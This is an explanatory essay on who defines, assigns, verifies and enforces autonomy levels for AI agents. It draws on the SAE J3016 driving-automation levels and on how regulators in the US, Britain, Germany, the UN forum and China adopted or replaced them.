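# Who Defines Autonomy Tiers for AI Agents: Vendors or Standards Bodies

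## What is an autonomy tier, and what does it mean to define one?

An autonomy tier, or level, is one step on a scale that sorts machines by how far they act without human involvement. Engineers have written such scales for factory equipment, undersea robots, ships and surgical machines, and the best-known one, SAE J3016, covers driving automation in cars. Researchers and companies now write them for AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that use tools to act in an environment and reach a goal. One example is a program that edits a company's source code, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. The developers of the most powerful models also publish safety frameworks, which are policies that name the abilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

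A tier number means only what its author defined it to mean. *INSYTE*, a classification framework by Porter, Calinescu and colleagues from the University of York, cites two scales in current use. A Level 3 car on the automotive scale has a human ready to take back control, but a Level 3 ship on the maritime scale does not. Someone chose where to draw each line, and a manufacturer, a regulator and a university laboratory could each have reasons to draw it elsewhere.

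### Agency, autonomy and capability

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers describe and test these systems, found no generally accepted definition of "AI agent". OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and its own use of tools. A fixed script that calls a language model and books a flight with nobody watching would arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. The confusion affects users too. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misjudged when they had to take over from an agent, and others hesitated to type a prompt because they could not tell how much the agent would do.

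Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without human involvement. Agency is a separate property, which in practice means the range of actions open to the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates the difference with two examples. One agent has only a calculator but runs continuously in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums unsupervised, so it has high autonomy and low agency. The other has many tools but frequently stops to ask its user for feedback, so it has more agency and less autonomy. An operator who is nervous about the second agent can reduce its agency by taking tools away or reduce its autonomy by making it ask more often.

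Capability is a separate concept, meaning what a system can do regardless of what its operator permits. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at ExxonMobil, describe how the company rates each system twice, from C1 to C5 for what it can do and from A1 to A5 for what it is allowed to do. One system, rated C4, maintains drilling-sensor data. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", it locates the gaps, checks the logs for a cause and launches a repair job. The company runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because an ungoverned repair job could corrupt other data systems downstream. Each component rates only C3 by itself but the assembled system rates C4, so even a careful rating depends on what the assessor counts as part of the system.

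Other writers use these words differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses "capabilities" for the actions an agent can execute with its tools, which is close to agency as described above. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as continuous and multidimensional, which is hard to reconcile with a single numbered scale. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers *designed* the agent to operate without its user. That definition favours the developer's account, because developers know the design intent best and outsiders can only observe what the agent does.

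The meaning of "autonomous" differs most between everyday usage and ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard vocabulary for AI. The standard reserves the word for a system that can modify "its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight, according to *autonomous systems*, an explainer from the Bavarian research institute bidt. In the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent has high autonomy if it decides and executes on its own. A coding agent that works alone for two days on a task its user chose would rank near the top by the glossary's definition, but it might not count as autonomous at all under the ISO/IEC one, because it cannot change its goal.

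### Where numbered levels came from

Porter and colleagues trace the first levels-of-automation taxonomy to factory floors in the 1950s. Later authors most often cite the scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), an MIT laboratory's technical report on remotely controlling underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The two engineers did not think anyone could yet build a fully autonomous robot for such work, but they wanted some of the benefits of autonomy, so they laid out ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer.

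*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw et al., 2011) reprints the short version of the scale that most people know. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the human approves. Level 6 gives the human a limited time to veto. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Scales for AI agents still use much of this, especially the distinction between a system that waits for approval and one that proceeds unless a human vetoes the action.

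The title of the original levels limited them to "a single elemental decisive step", but Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers applied them to whole jobs done by teams of people and machines. Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Applying them so broadly is a problem because autonomy depends on the task as well as the machine. Johnson and colleagues observe that almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. A car that can follow an empty road but cannot cope with traffic is "fully autonomous" or "semiautonomous" depending on which of those jobs the assessor has in mind. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels can be ranked from less to more autonomous. A computer that only gathers options for a human sounds less autonomous than one that picks an option, but it may hold most of the power if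 it filters the options and the human has no other way to learn what they were.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed part of this criticism in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They split automation into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and let a designer set a level for each. A research agent might then rate high on gathering information and low on carrying out actions. The drawback is that a system no longer has the single number that buyers, journalists and legislators find easy to use. Porter and colleagues found that most autonomy-based frameworks still assign each system a single overall level.

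### Sorting, requiring and triggering

A taxonomy classifies things without requiring anyone to do anything. ISO/IEC (2022), for example, present their AI vocabulary as terminology that other standards can draw on. A safety standard sets requirements, such as that the maker of an agent keep a log or fit a stop control that works within a second. The two are easy to confuse. The EU's new machinery rules define autonomous mobile machinery as machinery whose essential safety functions all work without an operator's constant attention. As bidt objects, a machine with a failed safety function would then no longer count as "autonomous", when the sensible conclusion is that it is no longer safe.

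A good taxonomy can also be too imprecise to base a requirement on. Porter and colleagues report that, during the debates on what became the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act, the responsible minister told Parliament that the SAE driving levels "lack the precision needed for technical standards".

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Feng and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both set such thresholds based on whether a model can autonomously complete certain long tasks, including AI research. Such a threshold differs from an autonomy tier because it measures the model's ability, and a model that can work alone may still be used in a product that asks permission at every step. Asking permission doesn't always make a product much safer, however. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that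 can earn money entirely alone and another that needs its user to click "approve" once. Only the first would pass a test of unaided work, although the practical risk is nearly the same.

### Four steps that different parties can hold

Any tier system that affects anyone involves defining the tiers, assigning a system to one of them, verifying the assignment, and attaching consequences to it. Suppose a fictional company, Northgate, sells a coding agent that fixes bugs in its customers' software and advertises it as Level 3, on a scale where Level 3 agents work by themselves but get approval for consequential changes.

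Whoever defined Level 3 also had to decide which actions count as "consequential." If deleting a test file does not count, many more products fit the tier. Northgate's product team, a university group, or a standards committee could have written that definition.

Northgate then assigns its agent to Level 3 based on the default settings. A bank buys the agent and turns off most of the approval prompts, so the same software now behaves like a Level 4 product, which the bank knows better than Northgate does. To verify the Level 3 claim, a testing firm might run the agent on several hundred bugs and count the consequential changes it makes without approval, but if the firm tests only the version Northgate supplies, it will learn nothing about the bank's. The Level 3 label is only marketing unless someone attaches consequences to the levels. For example, a regulator might require incident reports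 for everything at Level 4 and above, or an insurer might charge more for it.

Whether vendors or standards bodies define autonomy tiers is therefore four questions, which can have different answers. A committee might write a strict scale but let Northgate rate itself without any check. Or Northgate might write its own scale but submit to outside testing, under a law that punishes false claims. A cautious buyer could reasonably prefer the second arrangement, even though the vendor wrote the definitions.

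Existing schemes divide the work of defining, assigning and enforcing levels in different ways. ExxonMobil does all three itself, and Zheng and colleagues say that other organisations may want more levels or different boundaries. Combining these roles is less worrying at ExxonMobil than it would be at a vendor, because ExxonMobil is rating systems for its own use and bears much of the harm when one goes wrong, whereas a vendor's mistakes harm its customers.

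*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) divides the steps among several parties. It borrows five levels from Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington, which range from an agent that acts only on command to one that its user can only observe. The organisation deploying the agent picks the level it thinks fits and supplies twelve risk scores. A formula combines these into a low, medium or high risk tier with a list of recommended controls. Level 5 agents always fall in the high tier, whatever their risk scores. The controls for that tier include validation by a third party, meaning a body that neither builds nor sells the system. An organisation that scores its own agent too leniently may therefore never receive the recommendation for an outside check.

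Feng and colleagues would do that check much earlier. They propose that a developer argue for an autonomy level and submit a working agent, and that a government institute, a nonprofit or a company test the agent before issuing a certificate.

### Who sits on a standards committee

Standards bodies publish technical documents that committees have agreed on. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies (ISO, 2024). Any member body interested in a subject has a right to sit on its committee, and governmental and non-governmental international organisations also take part. A company has no vote of its own at ISO. Its engineers usually take part through a national body, either in that country's delegation or on the domestic committee that supports it.

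According to ISO/SAE (2021), the standards of SAE International, the engineering society behind the driving levels, are the work of more than 9,000 volunteer engineers and other professionals who do not represent their organisations. That rule keeps a company from formally instructing a delegate, but the company may still pay the delegate's salary and be where the delegate learned what is practical. Because AI agents are so new, many of the people who understand them best work for the firms that sell them, and a committee without these people would probably write a worse document. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, whose secretariat the American National Standards Institute holds, circulates drafts for comment before publication. On the cover of a draft about keeping AI systems controllable, ISO/IEC (2023) ask readers to declare any relevant patents they know of. This routine request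 allows for the possibility that some people in the process own what they are standardising.

A committee helps because its members disagree. If Northgate writes the scale alone, it can set a boundary just below its own product, but it will find this harder when competitors, customers and foreign delegations can object. This protection is weaker where every vendor wants the same thing, such as a loose definition of "consequential".

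Most of a committee's influence also ends at the first of the four steps. *BS EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023* (2023), the British Standards Institution's edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary, states that users are responsible for applying the document correctly and that compliance gives no immunity from legal obligations. A vendor can adopt the committee's terms and decide which of them describe its product without consulting the committee.

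## Who wrote the driving levels, and what do they say?

A committee wrote the definitions of the driving levels, and each manufacturer decides which level describes its own product. SAE J3016 sets out both the definitions and the manufacturer's role.

### From a German legal study to a joint standard

SAE formed its On-Road Automated Driving Committee in 2011. Barbara Wendling, an engineer at Mercedes-Benz's North American research company, chaired the task force that wrote the definitions. In Gardner Business Media's *Defining What Vehicle Automation Really Means*, she explains that engineers, legislators and regulators needed a shared vocabulary. "Self-driving", for example, could describe a car with nobody in it or a car whose driver was not controlling it at that moment.

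The task force started from five levels that a German government body, the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), had defined in a study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the task force "largely adopted" these levels because it wanted to build on existing work and change only what was necessary. It added a sixth level for full automation, adjusted the names and wrote supporting definitions. The carmakers' international trade association then aligned its own version of the BASt levels with SAE's.

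The US road safety agency, NHTSA, published a separate scale in May 2013, with five levels numbered 0 to 4. When SAE's first edition appeared in January 2014, "Level 4" was the highest level on NHTSA's scale but the second-highest on SAE's. NHTSA later adopted SAE's definitions. SAE International's first edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), concentrated on conditional, high and full automation, and described the lower levels only as points of reference, without complete definitions. The second edition (SAE International, 2016) defined all six levels.

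*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes how J3016 began as technical vocabulary and gradually came to cover human roles, then fleets and remote assistance centres. SAE wrote the 2021 edition with ISO, through a joint working group they formed in 2018. Wendling told SAE International that remote operation was one of the hardest issues the group faced. Her example was a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. The car is Level 3 if a person in a control centre steers it around with a joystick, but Level 4 if that person only sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself.

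A newer edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, published on 20 September 2026, replaces the short names of the levels with plainer descriptions. It describes Level 2, formerly "Partial Driving Automation", as a feature that helps with both steering and speed while the driver supervises it continually and steps in when necessary. SAE warns that these descriptions are not the definitions. They are still an improvement for car buyers, since the old name left out the driver's duty to supervise the whole time.

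ISO appears to be behind on its side of the revision. The German standards institute DIN's entry for the project, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, lists a planned technical specification at the committee-draft stage, with a start date of August 2023. The SAE and ISO texts were technically equivalent in 2021, but they will differ until ISO publishes its revision.

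### Whose engineers?

SAE's rule that committee members act as individuals, not for their employers, also applied to this task force. SAE International concludes from the rule that its standards represent "optimal technical content", which is a strong conclusion to draw from a membership rule. Wendling worked for Mercedes-Benz while she chaired the task force, but by 2021 she had moved to a research firm, Quantitative Scientific Solutions. Andy Christensen of Nissan drew the graphics. Wendling acknowledged that Americans were the document's main authors and that earlier editions contained a fair amount of North American jargon, much of which the work with ISO removed.

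The group's written principles are better evidence of whose needs it had in mind than its members' employment, which alone doesn't show that a company steered any definition. One principle is that the document should "be consistent with current industry practice". This is sensible, because engineers would have ignored definitions that matched nothing they were building, but it also means that existing products helped shape the categories. For example, Wendling said the line between remote driving and remote assistance was particularly important to companies developing driverless vehicles for restricted urban areas. That line lets such a company keep people on call and still describe its cars as Level 4.

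The basic division into levels came from BASt, a public institute that doesn't sell cars. Carmakers' employees refined that division, which was a better starting point than one of their own.

### The driving task, the fallback and the operating conditions

SAE's levels describe how a person and a machine share the work of driving. SAE uses the term "driving automation" and avoids "autonomous", even though many people call these the levels of autonomy. In robotics, "autonomous" suggests a self-sufficient machine, but some cars depend on outside communication. In law, it suggests self-government, but even the most advanced driving system obeys its user's commands.

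That work is the *dynamic driving task*, which covers everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic, including steering, controlling speed, watching for hazards, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It doesn't include choosing a destination or a departure time. A feature also has to do its part of the task in a sustained way. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car with no other automation is Level 0. Ordinary cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds a speed without reacting to the car in front.

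The *fallback* is the response when a feature fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle. A person or the system must then take over the driving or bring the car to a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition". The conditions a feature can handle are its *operational design domain*, and they can include types of road, weather, speed and time of day. The manufacturer sets these conditions, and SAE International adds in a footnote that the manufacturer may do so for business reasons, such as revenue potential, as well as technical ones.

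| Level (2021 name) | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 Conditional driving automation | System | System | User, on request | Limited |
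| 4 High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The biggest change for the person in the driver's seat comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver has to watch the road throughout. A Level 3 user may stop supervising but must be ready to take over when the car signals, and must also react to an obvious failure such as a burst tyre. The car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. At Level 4 nobody needs to respond. Level 5 removes the limits on operating conditions, though a system that could drive anywhere in the United States still qualifies if only legal or business reasons stop it from crossing into Canada.

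The operating conditions matter as much as the level. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather needs far more capable technology. As Johnson and colleagues pointed out, almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. SAE addresses this problem by saying that an accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 must give both its level and its operational design domain. People probably quote only the level, because it is a single digit and the domain can take a paragraph to describe.

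### Classifying a traffic-jam feature

SAE International sorts driving features by five criteria, applied as a series of questions. One example of such a feature is a manufacturer's system that drives in slow, dense traffic on motorways.

1. Does the feature control either steering or speed on a sustained basis? It follows the car ahead and adjusts its speed, so it is at least Level 1.
2. Does it control both at once? It also steers to stay in its lane, so it is at least Level 2.
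3. Does it also watch for objects and events and respond to them? The manufacturer designed it to notice a motorcycle cutting in and to brake, and the owner's manual tells drivers that they may look away. It is at least Level 3. If the design left some of the watching to the driver, it would be Level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback? When the traffic clears, the feature asks the driver to take over and relies on the driver to do so. It stays at Level 3.
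5. Do its operating conditions have limits? It works only in motorway jams, so it could not be Level 5 even if it handled every fallback.

A full description of a car's level includes the driving conditions, as in "Level 3 in dense traffic on motorways". The same car may be at Level 0 on the way to the motorway, because the level belongs to whichever feature is in use.

The fallback is the hardest part to judge from outside. A feature that can pull onto the hard shoulder by itself, but needs the driver on a bridge that has no shoulder, is still Level 3, because a Level 4 feature must be able to reach a minimal risk condition whenever it needs to. If the driver ignores the request to take over and the car stops in its lane with its hazard lights on, the feature remains Level 3, because SAE calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and does not count it as fallback. Yet a Level 4 car's minimal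 risk condition can also be a stop in its lane, so a witness could see a Level 3 car and a Level 4 car stop in the same way and be unable to tell which was which. The level depends on whether the manufacturer designed the feature to rely on the driver. SAE accepts this, and notes that the information needed to classify a feature "cannot be empirically derived".

### What the fine print gives manufacturers

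Under clause 8.1 of the 2021 edition, J3016 imposes no requirements. An engineer may say that a feature is not Level 4 because it occasionally relies on a remote person for the fallback, but should not conclude that it is "non-compliant" or "unsafe". Manufacturers therefore cannot break the standard, but they also have no grounds to present a level as proof of quality, since a dreadful feature can be Level 4 as readily as an excellent one. SAE makes the point more prominently in the 2026 edition, whose scope statement adds that the document "is not a safety standard".

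According to clause 8.3, the levels are categories, not a ranking. Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, and the numbers don't indicate technical sophistication or the order in which products should reach the market. A company with a good Level 2 feature can fairly cite this clause against a rival with a poor Level 3 one. But the clause is only partly convincing as a description of the scale. At each step, the machine does more of the driving or can drive in more places, and elsewhere in the document SAE calls Levels 3 to 5 "higher levels". The committee could have discouraged ranking by using names without numbers.

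The same clause rules out fractional levels, because they would leave it unclear whether the person in the driver's seat has to be ready to take over. A feature that can perform the fallback in most situations is Level 3, and its manufacturer may not call it a "partial" Level 4 or a Level 3.5. Suppliers were advertising "Level 2-Plus" products by 2021, and Wendling's response to SAE International was "There are no in-betweens!" But use of the document is voluntary, so the committee can reject the term but can't stop anyone from using it.

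Under clause 8.4, each feature has exactly one level, although a car can have several features at different levels. SAE gives the example of one car with Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. A manufacturer therefore cannot call its traffic-jam feature "Level 3 or 4". But under the wording SAE recommends for whole vehicles, it could call a car that only parks itself a "Level 4 ADS-equipped vehicle" (ADS stands for automated driving system), even if the owner does all the driving between car parks.

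Clause 8.2 gives manufacturers the most authority. Its heading describes levels as "Assigned, Rather than Measured", and the assigned level reflects the manufacturer's design intent. SAE International argues that no set of tests could conclusively verify a feature's level, so the assignment has to rest on what the manufacturer knows about the feature's design, development and testing. Poor performance does not automatically change the level. A Level 5 feature does not become Level 4 because it meets a road it cannot handle, and a Level 3 user who falls asleep is still, by definition, the person responsible for the fallback. Manufacturers had this authority before 2021, as SAE International wrote in 2016 that the manufacturer determines the level. The 2026 edition still defines each party's role by the system's design and not necessarily by how anyone performs.

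The clause also covers prototypes. If a company tests a Level 4 design on public roads with a supervising test driver, the feature is Level 4, and calling it Level 2 is incorrect. This makes sense, because otherwise every driverless car would count as driver assistance until the test driver got out, and the label would not show what the company was testing. The rule can also bring extra precautions. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) covers the training of test drivers for prototypes at Levels 3 to 5. However, companies declare their own design intent, and a company that declares Level 2 for similar software falls outside that guidance.

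Clause 8.2 limits which level a manufacturer can assign to a feature. A level specifies what the feature will do and what its users must do, and SAE bases those roles on both the design and the instructions that users receive. The instructions are public, so if an owner's manual tells drivers to watch the road at all times, anyone can point out that the feature is not Level 3. Outsiders can also dispute a label based on how the system operates, as in clause 8.1's example of a supposed Level 4 feature that sometimes needs a remote person for the fallback. But J3016 has no procedure for settling these disputes. Wendling expected other pressures to discourage mislabeling. She told SAE International that a company that promised Level 3 and delivered Level 2 would risk serious liability, and that its competitors would probably call it out. Those pressures mainly discourage companies from claiming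 too high a level. A company that claims too low a level promises its customers less and leaves more of the responsibility with the driver, so fewer people have a reason to object.

A design-intent rule would benefit the makers of AI agents even more, because their customers can change how a product behaves after buying it. If Northgate's scale contained a clause like 8.2, the company could keep calling its coding agent Level 3 after the bank had turned off most of the approval prompts, because the design would not have changed.

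## Which governments adopted the driving levels, and which wrote their own terms?

J3016 is voluntary, so its levels change a manufacturer's legal duties only where a government writes them into a rule. American regulators adopted them, first in guidance and later in orders and permits backed by penalties. Britain, Germany and the UN's forum for vehicle regulations wrote their own categories. China's national standard keeps the six levels but renames some of them.

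### The United States drops its own scale

NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) adopted the SAE definitions in place of the five-level scale the agency had published in 2013. The agency said that several sets of definitions existed and people needed a common one. The choice of scale had been contested until then, according to *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, an article in SAE's own magazine, Mobility Engineering.

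The policy made manufacturers responsible for determining their systems' levels "in conformity with SAE International's published definitions". NHTSA would review each designation and advise the manufacturer if it disagreed, but this was a weak check because NHTSA attached no penalty to ignoring its advice. J3016 has no such check, since clause 8.2 leaves the level to the manufacturer's design intent.

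NHTSA also added its own category, "highly automated vehicle", for everything at Levels 3 to 5, because at those levels the system monitors the road. It planned to ask the makers of these vehicles for a safety assessment letter covering 15 areas, with a company official's signature beside each one. It would ask for a new letter if a software update changed the speeds or types of road a system could handle. All of this was voluntary, and NHTSA wrote that it did not intend states to write the guidance into law. The agency replaced the policy a year later with a shorter voluntary one that kept the SAE levels.

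### Crash reports that depend on the level

The levels began to have consequences in June 2021, when NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and defines Levels 1 to 5 exactly as the April 2021 edition of J3016 does. The agency eased some of the reporting duties but kept the basic structure, as the law firm Sidley explains in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order.

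A company must report a serious crash within five days of learning about it if a Level 2 system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. A crash is serious if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag deploys. At Levels 3 to 5, a crash also qualifies if a vehicle has to be towed away. Companies with systems at these levels must also file monthly reports on lesser crashes, including any that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage. Level 1 systems are exempt.

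Suppose a car scrapes a parked van, causing $3,000 of damage and no injuries. The manufacturer has to report the scrape if the feature in use was Level 3, but not if it was Level 2. Failing to report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, so a company has some reason to prefer the lower label, though it would still have to report its worst crashes.

The order makes this harder for companies that test prototypes. It treats a prototype as an automated driving system, meaning Level 3 or above, if the finished version is intended to be one, even with a safety driver on board. As under J3016, the classification depends on what the company says it is trying to build.

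NHTSA reports that, under earlier versions of the order, some crash reports classified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and others classified automated driving systems as Level 2. The agency is working with the companies to correct the records. The first error increases a company's duties and the second reduces them, so some of the mislabelling was probably confusion, even though the definitions were detailed and the companies employed people who knew them.

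The public also learns less than NHTSA does. SAE considers a level incomplete without the operating conditions the feature was designed for, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential whether a vehicle was within those conditions when it crashed.

### California checks the label

A company needs a permit to operate a Level 3, 4 or 5 vehicle in autonomous mode on California's public roads. The Legislature wrote those levels into the state's Vehicle Code through Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). Some provisions took effect immediately, and the DMV is phasing in others.

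The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers vehicles that are "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Levels 3 to 5. To decide whether a vehicle qualifies, the DMV may use any relevant information, including manufacturer demonstrations, reports from other regulators and media stories. This matters because Uber and Tesla have both disputed whether the state's rules covered their cars. The DMV still has to apply SAE's definitions, under which design intent counts, but it no longer has to rely on the manufacturer's account of that intent.

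A vehicle's level also determines what its maker must do after getting a permit. California DMV's deployment rules require the maker of a Level 3 system to report each time a user takes over because the system has failed. At Levels 4 and 5, where there may be nobody to take over, the maker must report vehicles that get stuck. Since July 2026, the maker of a lighter Level 4 or 5 vehicle has also had to certify that its staff will answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds, and that it can direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes of an official's message. Tying these duties to the level makes sense, because a fire crew that finds a driverless car blocking a street needs someone to call.

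Level 2 cars need no such permit, but California restricts how companies sell them. Its *Vehicle Code section 24011.5* requires manufacturers to give buyers a notice describing what a partial automation feature can and can't do, and bars them from giving the feature a name that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. So a company that assigns Level 2 to avoid the permit rules can't advertise the car as autonomous.

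### Britain authorises vehicles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in Great Britain, sets its own two-part "self-driving test" in section 1 instead of using the SAE levels. The vehicle must be designed or adapted so that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing that safely and legally. A vehicle travels "autonomously" when equipment is controlling it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

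Design intent alone is therefore not enough to pass the British test. The Secretary of State decides whether a vehicle passes, taking into account where and in what circumstances it will drive itself. Unlike the SAE levels, the Act also sets a safety standard. It requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

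Authorisation changes who is responsible. While the feature is driving, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", and the state generally cannot prosecute them for the way the car drives. They still have to handle matters such as insurance, and they lose the immunity if they don't respond in time to a request to take over. A company, which the Act calls the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for the car's driving. An earlier Act, from 2018, requires the insurer to compensate the victim for injuries and damage first, then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

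The 2024 Act also lets ministers reserve marketing terms for authorised vehicles, and bans businesses from confusing drivers about whether a car can safely drive itself unmonitored. Much of the scheme needed further regulations, and in 2025 the government aimed to have all of it working in the second half of 2027.

### Germany and the UN regulations

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to cover vehicles with "highly or fully automated" driving functions. These terms come from BASt's levels. BASt's "highly automated" corresponds roughly to SAE Level 3, but SAE uses "high driving automation" for Level 4, so matching the terms by name would place a car one level too high.

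Sections 1a and 1b of the German Act require the function to obey traffic rules, let the driver override it at any time, and recognise when the driver needs to take over and give enough warning. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets these requirements. The driver may then look away from the road, but must take over on request or when it is obvious that the function can no longer handle the driving. Whoever switches the function on is still legally the driver. A person reading emails in the same car on a motorway would therefore be a driver with lighter duties in Germany, but a user-in-charge with immunity in Britain if the government had authorised the car.

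A second German law, from 2021, allows vehicles with no driver in approved operating areas. The Federal Motor Transport Authority grants the vehicle's operating permit, and the authority responsible under state law approves the area. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre remotely.

Germany's technical requirements rely heavily on UN regulations, which governments negotiate at a forum in Geneva. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed for extended periods without further driver input. It originally applied up to 60 km/h, but an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. People in the industry call these systems Level 3, but a manufacturer gets approval by showing an authority that the system behaves as the regulation requires, which the authority can test without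 assigning a level. For example, if the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must begin a manoeuvre to minimise the risk, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The system must check that the driver is still engaged and warn them if not. Because these systems have their own requirements, a manufacturer has less to gain by describing its product as mere assistance.

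### China keeps the six levels

China's national standard GB/T 40429-2021, in force since March 2022, sorts driving automation into Levels 0 to 5, much as SAE does. It calls Level 2 "combined driver assistance", a more cautious name than SAE's "partial driving automation". The "T" in its number marks the standard as only a recommendation, but in November 2023 four ministries used its definitions of Levels 3 and 4 to determine which vehicles could join a pilot scheme on public roads. The industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 cars, from Changan and Arcfox, in December 2025, each for specified roads and limited speeds.

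The ministry had already acted on advertising in April 2025, weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance. It told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do and to state their limits clearly. Reuters reported that it also barred advertisements for driver assistance from using the terms "autonomous driving" and "smart driving", which companies had used despite the standard.

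### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who defines | Who assigns | Who verifies | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal policy, 2016 | SAE | Manufacturer | NHTSA reviews and advises | Voluntary guidance |
| US crash-reporting order | SAE (April 2021 edition) | Reporting company | NHTSA, after reports arrive | Reporting duties, with civil penalties |
| California permits | SAE (April 2021 edition) | Manufacturer, in its application | DMV, using any relevant information | Permit, reporting and emergency duties |
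| Great Britain, 2024 Act | Parliament | Secretary of State | Secretary of State | Immunity for the user, duties for a company, limits on marketing |
| Germany, 2017 law | Federal legislature | Manufacturer, by binding declaration | Vehicle approval authority | Driver may look away |
| Germany, 2021 law | Federal legislature | Federal authority, on application | Federal authority; state-law authority for the area | Driverless operation with a supervisor |
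| UN Regulations 157 and 171 | Governments | Manufacturer, in its application | National approval authority | Approval that other participating countries recognise |
| China | National standards body | Manufacturer | Industry ministry, for the Level 3 and 4 pilot | Entry to the pilot, limits on advertising |

### Why some lawmakers avoided the levels

British and German lawmakers had to decide who is responsible when a car drives badly, and the SAE levels are not a clear guide to that. Level 3 is the hardest case because its user must react to an obvious failure even if the car gives no warning, so a prosecutor would have to argue about how obvious the failure was. Britain largely avoided this argument by making the user's immunity depend on whether the car had asked them to take over. Germany accepted that such arguments would arise and required drivers to notice obvious problems.

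The consequences of a wrong label also differ. If a company wrongly reports a Level 3 system as Level 2, NHTSA misses reports of some minor crashes, which it can request later. If a British driver were immune from prosecution because a manufacturer had assigned its car a high level, a wrong label could leave nobody responsible for a death. A government can reasonably let companies classify themselves for statistics but insist on deciding for itself who can be prosecuted. Manufacturers still have a role in both countries, however, since the British test includes design intent and the German law of 2017 requires the manufacturer's declaration.

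The adopters gained definitions that engineers already used, without spending years writing their own. They also gained consistency, which NHTSA wanted so that a manufacturer could build one fleet "rather than 50 different versions" for different states. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) calls J3016 the leading standards document in the field and cites greater clarity as the reason for aligning the department's terms with it.

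Companies can also use a borrowed vocabulary to argue against the regulator. When the California DMV proposed its own definitions of remote drivers and remote assistants, the industry objected that the department's requirements did not match industry standards. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) records that the department changed both definitions to follow J3016. The change may well have improved the definitions, but it meant that the regulator set aside its initial view to follow a document written largely by industry engineers.

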